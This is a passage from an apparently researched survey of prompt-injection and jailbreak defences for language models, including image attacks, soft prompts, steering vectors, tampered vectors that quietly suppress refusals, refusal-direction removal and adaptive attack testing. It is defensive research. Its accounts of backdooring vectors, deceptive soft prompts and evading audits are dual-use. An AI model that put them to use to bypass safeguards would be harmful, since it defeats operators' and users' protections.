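| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The GPT-6 Astra figure is for a version with safeguards enabled. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, so it is safer to compare each model with its predecessor than with the other company's model. Neither company's figure separates instructions that arrived as text from those that arrived in a screenshot.

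Anthropic reported that when Opus 5 was used as a web browser agent, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Browser agents can read a page's underlying text as well as a picture of it, so this result doesn't establish that the model resists hostile images.

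Progress has continued since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included.

A model that is very good at resisting injections, such as a stranger's instructions on a web page, can still be fairly willing to help a user who asks for something harmful. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, run without the safeguards it adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The supermarket would therefore have to test its assistant against both injections and jailbreaks.

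### Are images a weaker point than text?

In tests on the open models of 2023 by Carlini and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues, images were clearly an easier way than text to jailbreak a model if the attacker had its weights. That advantage depends on calculating how each pixel affects the answer, which an attacker can't do on a closed model. If wordless images made using open models don't work on the closed model either, the attacker is left mostly with pictures of words, or with pictures that accompany a typed request. The attacker could type the same words that a picture contains, but the picture would be the better choice if the model's refusals were weaker for images, or if a filter checked only typed text.

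Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded through a graphical interface and never in the coding test. The two tests involved different tasks and different targets for an attacker, so the gap doesn't show that the model is much more vulnerable to images than to text. An agent clicking through unfamiliar websites has more opportunities to be misled than one editing files, whether the hostile words arrive as text or in an image.

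It is unclear whether current commercial models are more vulnerable to hostile images than to hostile text, though older open models were. A fair test would give the same model the same hostile sentence as page text and in a screenshot, with the task, safeguards and number of attempts unchanged. Nagaraja and colleagues could have tested this by also typing the hidden instruction, but they report only the image version. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't include this comparison either.

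### Training and filtering

Training against simulated attacks seems to have helped most. OpenAI generates hostile inputs with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then trains its models to resist them while still completing their legitimate tasks. On OpenAI's internal test of hostile instructions in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, which is about an eighteenfold drop in the failure rate. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

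This kind of training could plausibly protect against words in screenshots. If a model has learned to check whether an instruction came from its user, it shouldn't matter much whether the instruction arrived as text or as pixels. Changes to an image that add no words are harder to defend against this way, because they may contain nothing the model can recognise as an instruction from someone else.

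Filters have a similar limitation. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest using software to extract any text from a picture and check it before the model responds. This suits the attack they studied, because the words that worked best on the model were also the easiest to find. In a supermarket, the filter would need to allow legitimate instructions, such as "take two tablets with water" on a medicine box. It would also miss any attack in a picture without words.

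They also suggest replacing the picture with a written description tailored to the user's question. The assistant would then never receive the image's vectors, so an image without words in it couldn't act on the assistant directly. But a model still has to describe the picture, and if the image makes that model praise a supplier's biscuits, the assistant would receive the praise as ordinary text. The description may also leave out a detail the customer needs.

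Another option is to alter the picture and see whether the model's answer changes. Chen, Li and colleagues recommend checking for consistency across variants of an input, which should catch images whose effect is easily disrupted. This check would probably catch Shao and colleagues' protected photos, but it might miss Bai and colleagues' photos, which withstood blurring and noise better.

Operators can also use a guard model to check the answer instead of the picture. This works the same way whether the attack used text, pixels or both, and it can block dangerous advice. But it wouldn't detect that an attack had caused a flattering description of a supplier's biscuits, because a customer who liked them could have written the same thing.

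## What new risks come with a control signal nobody can read?

Although an attacker can dispute a written rule, the operator can also check it. The supermarket's lawyer can read "Do not give medical advice" and ask whether it covers plasters. If someone adds "except about our own-brand products", the lawyer can compare the rule with last week's version, see the new words, and ask who added them and why. The lawyer can do all this without knowing how the model works.

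A soft prompt or steering vector is a list of numbers, and the lawyer learns nothing by reading it. Comparing two versions doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues trained their five-vector defence against prompt injection five times on the same model. Training starts from random numbers, so each run produced different vectors, but all five sets performed similarly, letting through between 1.5% and 4.2% of the attacks on one benchmark. If the supermarket retrained its vectors, nearly every number would change, whether or not the rule had changed.

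A reviewer who reads a text prompt can see what the operator wanted and test whether the model does it. The test is necessary because even harmless-looking personality prompts can make a model much easier to jailbreak. With a vector, the reviewer can learn what the operator wanted only if someone has written a description, and the description may be wrong.

### Why the nearest words can mislead

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to look up the vocabulary word closest to each vector. This method suits Chen and colleagues' vectors poorly because they are over a hundred times larger than a typical word's embedding. An auditor could easily tell from a vector's size that it isn't a word, but not what it does. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language,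 so comparing them with words may be misleading. They argued that this difference could make deployed models vulnerable to malicious manipulation.

The nearest words can also be deliberately false. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They also chose a sentence that had nothing to do with the task, and minimised

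task error + γ × distance from the sentence's embeddings

where γ sets how much the second part matters. One of the resulting prompts sorted news stories with 89% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The team tried 62 sentences in all. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen sentence almost perfectly, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less. Prompts whose nearest words correctly described the task did no better than the others.

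This is possible because infinitely many vectors in the embedding space share the same nearest word, and later layers can respond very differently to two of them. The effect was stronger in larger models, with the loss of accuracy shrinking from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found the same thing in models that generate and recognise images. One of the 4,800 embeddings they trained had "cat" as its nearest word but made an image generator draw a vase.

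Khashabi and colleagues describe how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. The supplier sells a soft prompt that ranks job applications and shows customers the words nearest to it, which look harmless, but the prompt marks down a minority group. Customers who try it on a few applications may not notice. The experiments used small, old models and simple tasks, but the argument about regions applies to any model that looks words up in an embedding table.

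An auditor might prefer prompts trained to be readable. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried this on GPT-2 with two methods that search for prompts automatically. They found that prompts that were easier to interpret did the task less well.

### Asking the model instead

A better approach may be to let the model process the soft prompt and then ask the model what the prompt means. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva did this for a range of tasks in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) and often got accurate descriptions. The descriptions were more faithful for soft prompts that did their task better. A more elaborate version of the method also revealed biased features in some soft prompts, which accompanied biased predictions. The customers in the job application example would need this kind of warning.

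How well a model can explain a soft prompt depends on how the soft prompt was trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt of four vectors that made Gemma 3 4B behave almost exactly as if it had been told "Be concise." The words nearest to those vectors included "London" and a fragment of Korean. When the researchers put the soft prompt in front of a message and asked the model what the instruction meant, some of the answers were muddled, such as "Rewrite." With a soft prompt for replying in Spanish, the model followed the instruction while trying to describe it, and wrote all of its descriptions in Spanish.

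The researchers then trained the vectors to fill the gap in phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". The new soft prompt for conciseness was just as effective, and this time the model described it as "Be concise." It described the one for Spanish responses, in English, as "Please respond in Spanish."

An operator could ask suppliers to train their soft prompts this way, but a dishonest supplier would have no reason to comply. The tests also covered only a few simple instructions on one small model. If a soft prompt had a harmless main effect and a harmful second one, the model might describe only the harmless one.

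An auditor can also measure a control signal's effect directly instead of relying on a description of it. Zheng and colleagues, for example, calculated how far a safety prompt moved a model towards refusing each question. The same approach works for vectors, but it only reveals problems on the questions the auditor thinks to include.

### A shared vector with a second effect

Hobbyists already publish steering vectors for popular open models, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, can load one with a single setting. The supermarket's host might download a vector that makes the assistant answer in Spanish, without knowing much about who made it.

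Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that a supplier can tamper with a steering vector so that it keeps its advertised effect but also suppresses refusals. They tested four traits, including answering in Spanish and writing in lowercase, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the tampered vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests without any jailbreak, depending on the trait and model. With the corresponding untampered vectors, the models answered at most 11% in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the other.

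This differs from the accidental harm that ordinary vectors can cause, because the supplier can make sure that the vector passes the obvious checks. A careful host might do three things:

- Recompute the vector from the example texts supplied with it. This gives a perfect match, because the tampering is in the texts.
- Test the vector on ordinary requests. In most cases the advertised trait appeared about as often as with the honest vector, and sometimes more often.
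- Read the example texts. The changes were small, and most of them replaced a word with something like a synonym.

The team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to flag anything harmful or suspicious in the texts. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control group and none of the harmless ones, so it could do the task. But it flagged only 17 of 960 tampered texts. Eleven of those were versions of one text about explaining a refrigerator to a child, where a swapped noun happened to sound inappropriate.

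A vector isn't necessarily safe just because people can read the texts used to make it. Each text looked harmless on its own, and the harm appeared only in the average difference between the texts' activations.

### Detecting and repairing a tampered vector

The tampering was much easier to detect in the vector itself. Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured each vector's cosine similarity to the reversed refusal direction, so a higher value means a stronger push away from refusing. The honest vectors scored between -0.10 and 0.10, while the tampered ones averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. A host that rejected vectors scoring above 0.15, for example, would have accepted every honest vector in the study and caught nearly all of the tampered ones.

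The host could also repair a vector by subtracting the part along the refusal direction. On average, this removed 82% of the extra harmful answers that the tampering had caused. The rates of the advertised traits changed by no more than 9 percentage points.

The same repair did much less for the ordinary vectors in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. One likely reason is that the tampering was designed to push along the direction that the repair removes, whereas an ordinary vector can disturb refusal in several ways at once. The two studies also measured different things, one using direct requests and the other jailbreaks.

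A supplier who knew about the check could try to stay below the threshold. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on the case where tampering had worked best, the lowercase vector for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Vector | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Honest | 4.3% |
| Tampered, no limit on similarity | 55% |
| Tampered, similarity capped at 0.10 | 5.7% |

With the cap, the supplier regained only about 3% of the damage. It regained no more than 9% with any cap tested, the loosest of which was 0.30. This is encouraging because the supplier knew the defence and still mostly failed.

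However, it covers only one trait on one model, and a supplier who pushed along the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues' most damaging features barely overlapped with that direction, so a vector can pass this check and still do harm. The check also tests for only one kind of harm. If a supplier's vector made the assistant favour a brand of biscuits, there would be no reason to expect it to overlap with the refusal direction, and the host would have to suspect favouritism before testing for it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend testing a shared vector on hostile requests as well as the ones it was made for.

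Only someone who can read the model's activations can run the similarity check. The host can, but an operator that rents the model has to trust the host's report of the result.

### What holding the weights changes

Someone who can write embeddings or activations directly can control a model's output without finding a persuasive prompt. Mishra and colleagues, for example, used steering to get harmful answers from a model trained to resist attacks. Soft prompts offer the same kind of control at the model's input, and safety researchers can use them to test how deeply safety training has changed a model.

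In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by counting the soft prompt vectors needed to produce it. The distance is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T, where L(n) is the model's error on the behaviour with the best soft prompt of n vectors and T is the highest acceptable error. Four vectors were enough to make even a tiny model repeat a single token almost perfectly, while predicting chess moves kept improving up to hundreds of vectors. If only a few vectors could bring out a dangerous behaviour, that would suggest safety training had barely hidden it.

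Nordby also trained soft prompts to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Chat training had made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its error from 2.310 to 2.334. With 64 trained vectors in front of each version's input, the errors were 2.285 for the original model and 2.294 for the chat model, so the gap shrank by almost two-thirds without any change to the chat model's weights. In sample conversations, the chat model with these vectors still acted as an assistant, but it was much more willing to go along with questionable requests. The experiment shows that input vectors can partly reverse training, but Nordby didn't measure how often the model answered harmful requests, so it's unclear how well the vectors work as a jailbreak.

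Nordby argues that the method is hard to misuse against a hosted model, because an attacker needs both the model's weights and a way to feed in embeddings. This holds for a service that accepts only text. But a host might let operators upload their own soft prompts, so that the supermarket can install a defensive one. If the model's weights are public, a malicious operator could then upload a soft prompt that undoes refusals. Chen and colleagues' arrangement avoids this problem if the host trains the vectors and operators can only switch them on or off.

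Developers of open models can't stop people from editing the activations, but they may be able to make refusal harder to remove. Attackers with white-box access can suppress refusal by removing a single direction from the activations. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traces this weakness partly to the repetitive way refusals begin. If most refusals in the training data start with the same word, training pushes the model's internal states in much the same direction each time.

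Stable rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. For the first words of the training refusals, it is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word. It equals 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 16 if sixteen first words are equally common. Labunets measured a much smaller spread in the model's internal states behind existing refusals, with a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

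Labunets then trained copies of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals used between 1 and 16 different opening words, and its training ended once it refused at least 60% of the questions. Refusals with more varied openings were more spread out, and removing a single direction weakened them less.

This change would take little effort, but the evidence comes from one small model and a single kind of attack. Labunets didn't test attacks that remove several directions, and says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model.

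### Is an unreadable instruction a better secret?

Unreadability also helps prevent written system prompts from leaking word for word, which they often do, because a model can't recite a vector. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* tests how much protection this gives. The team started with random vectors and trained them until the model answered a set of sample requests nearly the same way as it did with the written system prompt. They then tried three ways of recovering the original text.

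*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* makes a good case that soft prompts keep the wording of an instruction secret. It tested three attacks. The first only sent messages to the model, and it generally failed. The other two assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and the soft prompt itself. One of these also generally failed, and the other recovered single words but no meaningful text. However, a thief who runs the same model might not need the wording, because the stolen vectors would work as they are.

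The meaning of a soft prompt is harder to keep secret, because the model is supposed to behave as it would with the text prompt, and customers can get the same clues from its behaviour.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* comes close to recovering a steering vector's meaning from behaviour alone. The researchers steered Gemma into writing like a brooding literary narrator, then trained a soft prompt to imitate the steered model's output. The soft prompt reproduced about two-thirds of the change. When they asked the model to describe it, the answers included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and an instruction to be a dark and self-aware narrator, but also two names the model seems to have invented. The method requires the model's weights and its exact probabilities for each token, which a supermarket customer wouldn't normally have. The researchers didn't try it on a vector that makes a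 model refuse.

Any progress in reading vectors would also make them less secret. If an auditor can ask the model what a soft prompt means and get the answer "Be concise", a customer who asks the same question may get it too.

This loss matters less for a safety rule than for a trade secret, because the assistant's refusals reveal the rule anyway. The supermarket has more reason to worry that its own staff can't check the rule.

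An operator can get some of both benefits by writing the rule in English, training a soft prompt to imitate it, and keeping the English version where the lawyer can review it but customers can't see it. But training matches the soft prompt to the English version only on sample requests, so someone still has to check that the soft prompt follows the rule on other requests, including jailbreaks.

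## How hard have these defences been tested?

Most of the attack success rates for soft prompts and steering vectors come from tests using attacks that predate the defence. If the supermarket tries 1,000 old jailbreaks on its assistant and ten still work, the attack success rate is only 1%, but a customer who finds one of those ten can use it every time. A customer who knows how the defence works can also write a new jailbreak to get past it.

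Defences fitted to known attacks may not stop new ones. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained their vectors on failed and successful jailbreaks, but switched to stories and advice because the vectors worked poorly against jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences for image classifiers, including some published at leading conferences. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection, and only training that kept searching for new attacks made classifiers meaningfully more robust. Nasr and colleagues also retested 12 published defences for language models, none of which was a soft prompt or a steering vector. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

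### Which attackers did each team try?

One of the more thorough tests concerns a steering defence against prompt injection. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, built a steering vector d from matched cases where a model did and didn't obey an instruction hidden in retrieved text. When the model reads a web page, an email or other retrieved text, each token's state h becomes

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

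where α is the strength and σ measures how much states normally vary along d. Subtracting ασd turns the state away from "treat this as an instruction", and the rest of the formula restores its original length. The method doesn't edit the user's own messages, so it isn't a defence against jailbreaks.

The table shows the attackers that four teams tested against. "Optimised text" means text that a program searched for or revised to make the attack work better. The white-box attackers had the model's weights and the defence's vectors.

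| Defence | Prewritten text | Optimised text | Multi-turn | Human | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five soft-prompt vectors, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| RePS vectors, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Constitution vectors, Lowet and Kurzeja | Yes | Yes, using replies only | Yes | No | No |
| CounterSteer, Russinovich | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | Old messages only | Yes |

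Lowet and Kurzeja say they didn't test white-box attacks optimised against their vectors, because they designed the method for a host that controls the model and offers it through an interface. This is reasonable for a rented model. But if the supermarket runs an open model with public vectors, an attacker can download both.

The RePS tests used only two families of attack, and neither involved searching for text that works well against the vector. The vectors' advantage over system prompts might therefore shrink against a more persistent attacker.

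Soft-prompt defences against jailbreaks, such as those from Tang and colleagues and from Obidov and colleagues, have been tested less rigorously than Chen and colleagues' defence against prompt injections. Neither Tang's team nor Obidov's reports attacks that use text optimised against its defence.

### When the attacker knows the vector

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) sets a suitably high standard for such tests by assuming an attacker who has the model's weights and activations as well as the defence's internal directions and detection thresholds.

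Russinovich gave an attacker similar knowledge of CounterSteer, including the exact vector. The attacker's optimised text succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. With no defence, the same text succeeded in 22 cases, fewer than the 26 for plain injections. The search may therefore have failed to find strong attacks, in which case the result is little evidence of how well the defence works.

In another test, a program rewrote each injection over six rounds based on the defended model's behaviour. CounterSteer reduced the injections' success rate from 67% to 18% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and from 73% to 19% on Qwen3-30B. On gpt-oss-20b, most of the successes came from the starting texts, and rewriting them raised the success rate by less than 3 percentage points.

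Russinovich replayed 2,018 human-written attacks that had worked in a public competition, and none worked against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b. But the attacks targeted other systems, and only about 6% worked on gpt-oss-20b without a defence. A live contest would be more informative, since attackers could learn from their failures.

CounterSteer did much worse when the attacker tried to change a detail of a legitimate action. Suppose the supermarket's agent has to pay an invoice, and a line in the supplier's email gives a false correction to the account number. If the attack works, the agent pays the invoice as asked, but to the wrong person. An attacker who searched through 24 wordings succeeded at least once in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without a defence. The success rate per attempt fell much further, from 71% to 30%. The most successful wordings were bland corrections, whereas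 CounterSteer's vector came from instructions that claimed authority.

Two other steering defences resisted attacks in smaller tests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) pushes the model towards refusal with a vector that varies with the request. An attacker with full access to the steering method succeeded 42.5% of the time against undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 20.5% against a constant refusal vector and 4.5% against AlphaSteer. The varying vector was harder to beat than the constant one in this test, even though its dependence on the request could give an attacker something to manipulate. The attacker's search ran for only 200 steps, so a longer one might have succeeded more often.

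*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested a defence that removes a jailbreak direction from the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B when the activations move too far along it. An image patch made without knowledge of the defence succeeded on 79 of 100 examples with the defence off and 12 with it on. Patches made with full knowledge of the defence succeeded on 6 to 14.

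These results are encouraging because knowing the vector didn't help the attackers much. But each defence's own developers ran the tests, and they had less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for an attack that worked.

### What counts as a success?

The simplest way to check whether a jailbreak worked is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Suppose someone asks a supermarket's AI assistant for medical advice. A phrase matcher will probably count "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice, but most adults take two" as a refusal, even though it gives a dose. It may also count "Our pharmacist can help with that" as a successful attack, because the reply contains no stock refusal. Steering can change how a model words its refusals, so this scoring could make one method look safer than another even when their answers are equally safe.

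Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 20 attacks and nine defences on up to 11 models, with 100 harmful requests, and scored the answers with three automated judges. One of the defences was RPO, the suffix of optimised text. The judges disagreed about whether it helped:

| Judge | Change in attack success with RPO |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the answer | 3.2 points higher |
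| Classifier that also reads a description of the forbidden behaviour | 0.8 points lower |
| Refusal-phrase matcher | 2.0 points lower |

The middle result is too small to distinguish from zero, but the other two are statistically detectable and are in opposite directions. RPO may have made refusal phrases more common without making the answers safer.

The classifier's harmfulness ratings also depend on which prompt it is given with each answer. For one jailbreak, Hong and colleagues ran the classifier twice on the same saved answers. It labelled between 83% and 94% of them harmful when it was also given the full jailbreak, and between 3% and 18% when it was given the original request instead.

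A defence can look much stronger under a stricter definition of a successful attack. In the test where an attacker changed details of legitimate actions, CounterSteer failed in 13 of 18 cases when any such change counted, but in only one when the attacker's exact text had to appear.

Studies of different channels also define a successful attack differently. Chen and colleagues counted their optimised attack as successful when the reply began with the word "hacked", while Lowet and Kurzeja required a harmful answer that was specific and convincing. The success rates in the two studies therefore can't be compared.

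Small samples add further uncertainty. The 2 successes in 52 white-box attempts on CounterSteer are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. Repeating a test can also change the result. In Russinovich's tests, attacks on undefended Qwen3-30B succeeded 48.9% of the time in one run and 45.7% in another, although the settings were meant to remove randomness. One alternative version of CounterSteer won every comparison during development but lost in the final test on new examples.

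### From small models to deployed ones

Most of the evidence comes from open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. CounterSteer also tested models with 31 and 106 billion parameters, but ran no adaptive tests on them.

Small models can appear safe because they don't understand the attack. Hong and colleagues found that in 20.3% of cases, five small open models gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the same request rewritten as a jailbreak. The rate was 4.2% for six hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. A steering vector that makes a small model worse at understanding complicated requests could lower attack success in the same way, and this protection might disappear on a more capable model.

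A defence also has less room to improve larger commercial models. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time on average across 16 attacks. But one attack that searched for better prompts succeeded 41.8% of the time, so a defence might still help against persistent attackers. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect their vectors would improve a model less if its developer had already trained it extensively on a constitution.

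Other researchers have started to reuse these defences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained DefensiveTokens for its own system, but that system uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Chen and colleagues had already tested. None of the soft-prompt or steering defences discussed here comes with measurements from a large commercial model in everyday use. A company hosting such a model could report attack success and over-refusal with the defence on and off, without publishing its vectors.

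### An experiment to separate words from vectors

A team could test whether an instruction is more robust when it isn't written in words by giving one model the same policy in four forms: a handwritten prompt, a text prompt optimised by a program, a soft prompt and a steering vector. In the supermarket example, the policy might be to decline medical questions but still tell customers where the painkillers are. The three optimised forms should use the same training examples and similar amounts of computing power.

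The team would then adjust each form until the model refused the same share of harmless requests, say 5%. This is easy with a steering vector, which has a strength setting. Lowet and Kurzeja varied this setting to plot how resistance to attack traded off against answering harmless requests, but each system prompt gave them only one point. For text, the team would have to try many wordings and keep those with refusal rates closest to 5%.

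Attackers should know the same amount about each form of defence. One group would see only the model's replies, while another would have the weights and the prompt or vectors. Each group would get the same number of attempts against each form and would start a new search each time. Reusing jailbreaks developed against the written prompt would unfairly favour soft prompts, steering vectors and image embeddings.

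The optimised text and the soft prompt would occupy the same position in the input, so if the soft prompt did better, the likely reason would be that it can use vectors that match no words. A steering vector also differs in position, because it usually acts on every token of the answer. A fifth form, with the steering vector added only at the prompt's usual position, would help to separate the effect of position from the effect of using such vectors.

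The test would also need to be much larger than most so far. To distinguish a 10% success rate from a 15% one by the usual statistical standards, the team would need roughly 700 independent harmful requests for each form.

Chen and colleagues compared three of the four forms, but the optimised text was found with a weaker search and made the models less useful. Russinovich compared handwritten text with steering at fairly similar levels of usefulness. The table shows results for prewritten injections on gpt-oss-20b. Its last column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed as a share of the number completed without a defence.

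| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Marking retrieved text with special symbols | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Repeating the user's task after the text | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| Written reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

Steering did much better than any of the written defences here, and its advantage persisted when a program rewrote the attacks. The result was less clear on Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the task reduced attack success on that model to 0.6%, compared with 5.0% for CounterSteer, but also cut completion of ordinary tasks to 73%. These tests covered prompt injections, not jailbreaks, and nobody had optimised the written defences. Russinovich also didn't test DefensiveTokens, which the paper calls the nearest alternative that leaves the model's weights unchanged.
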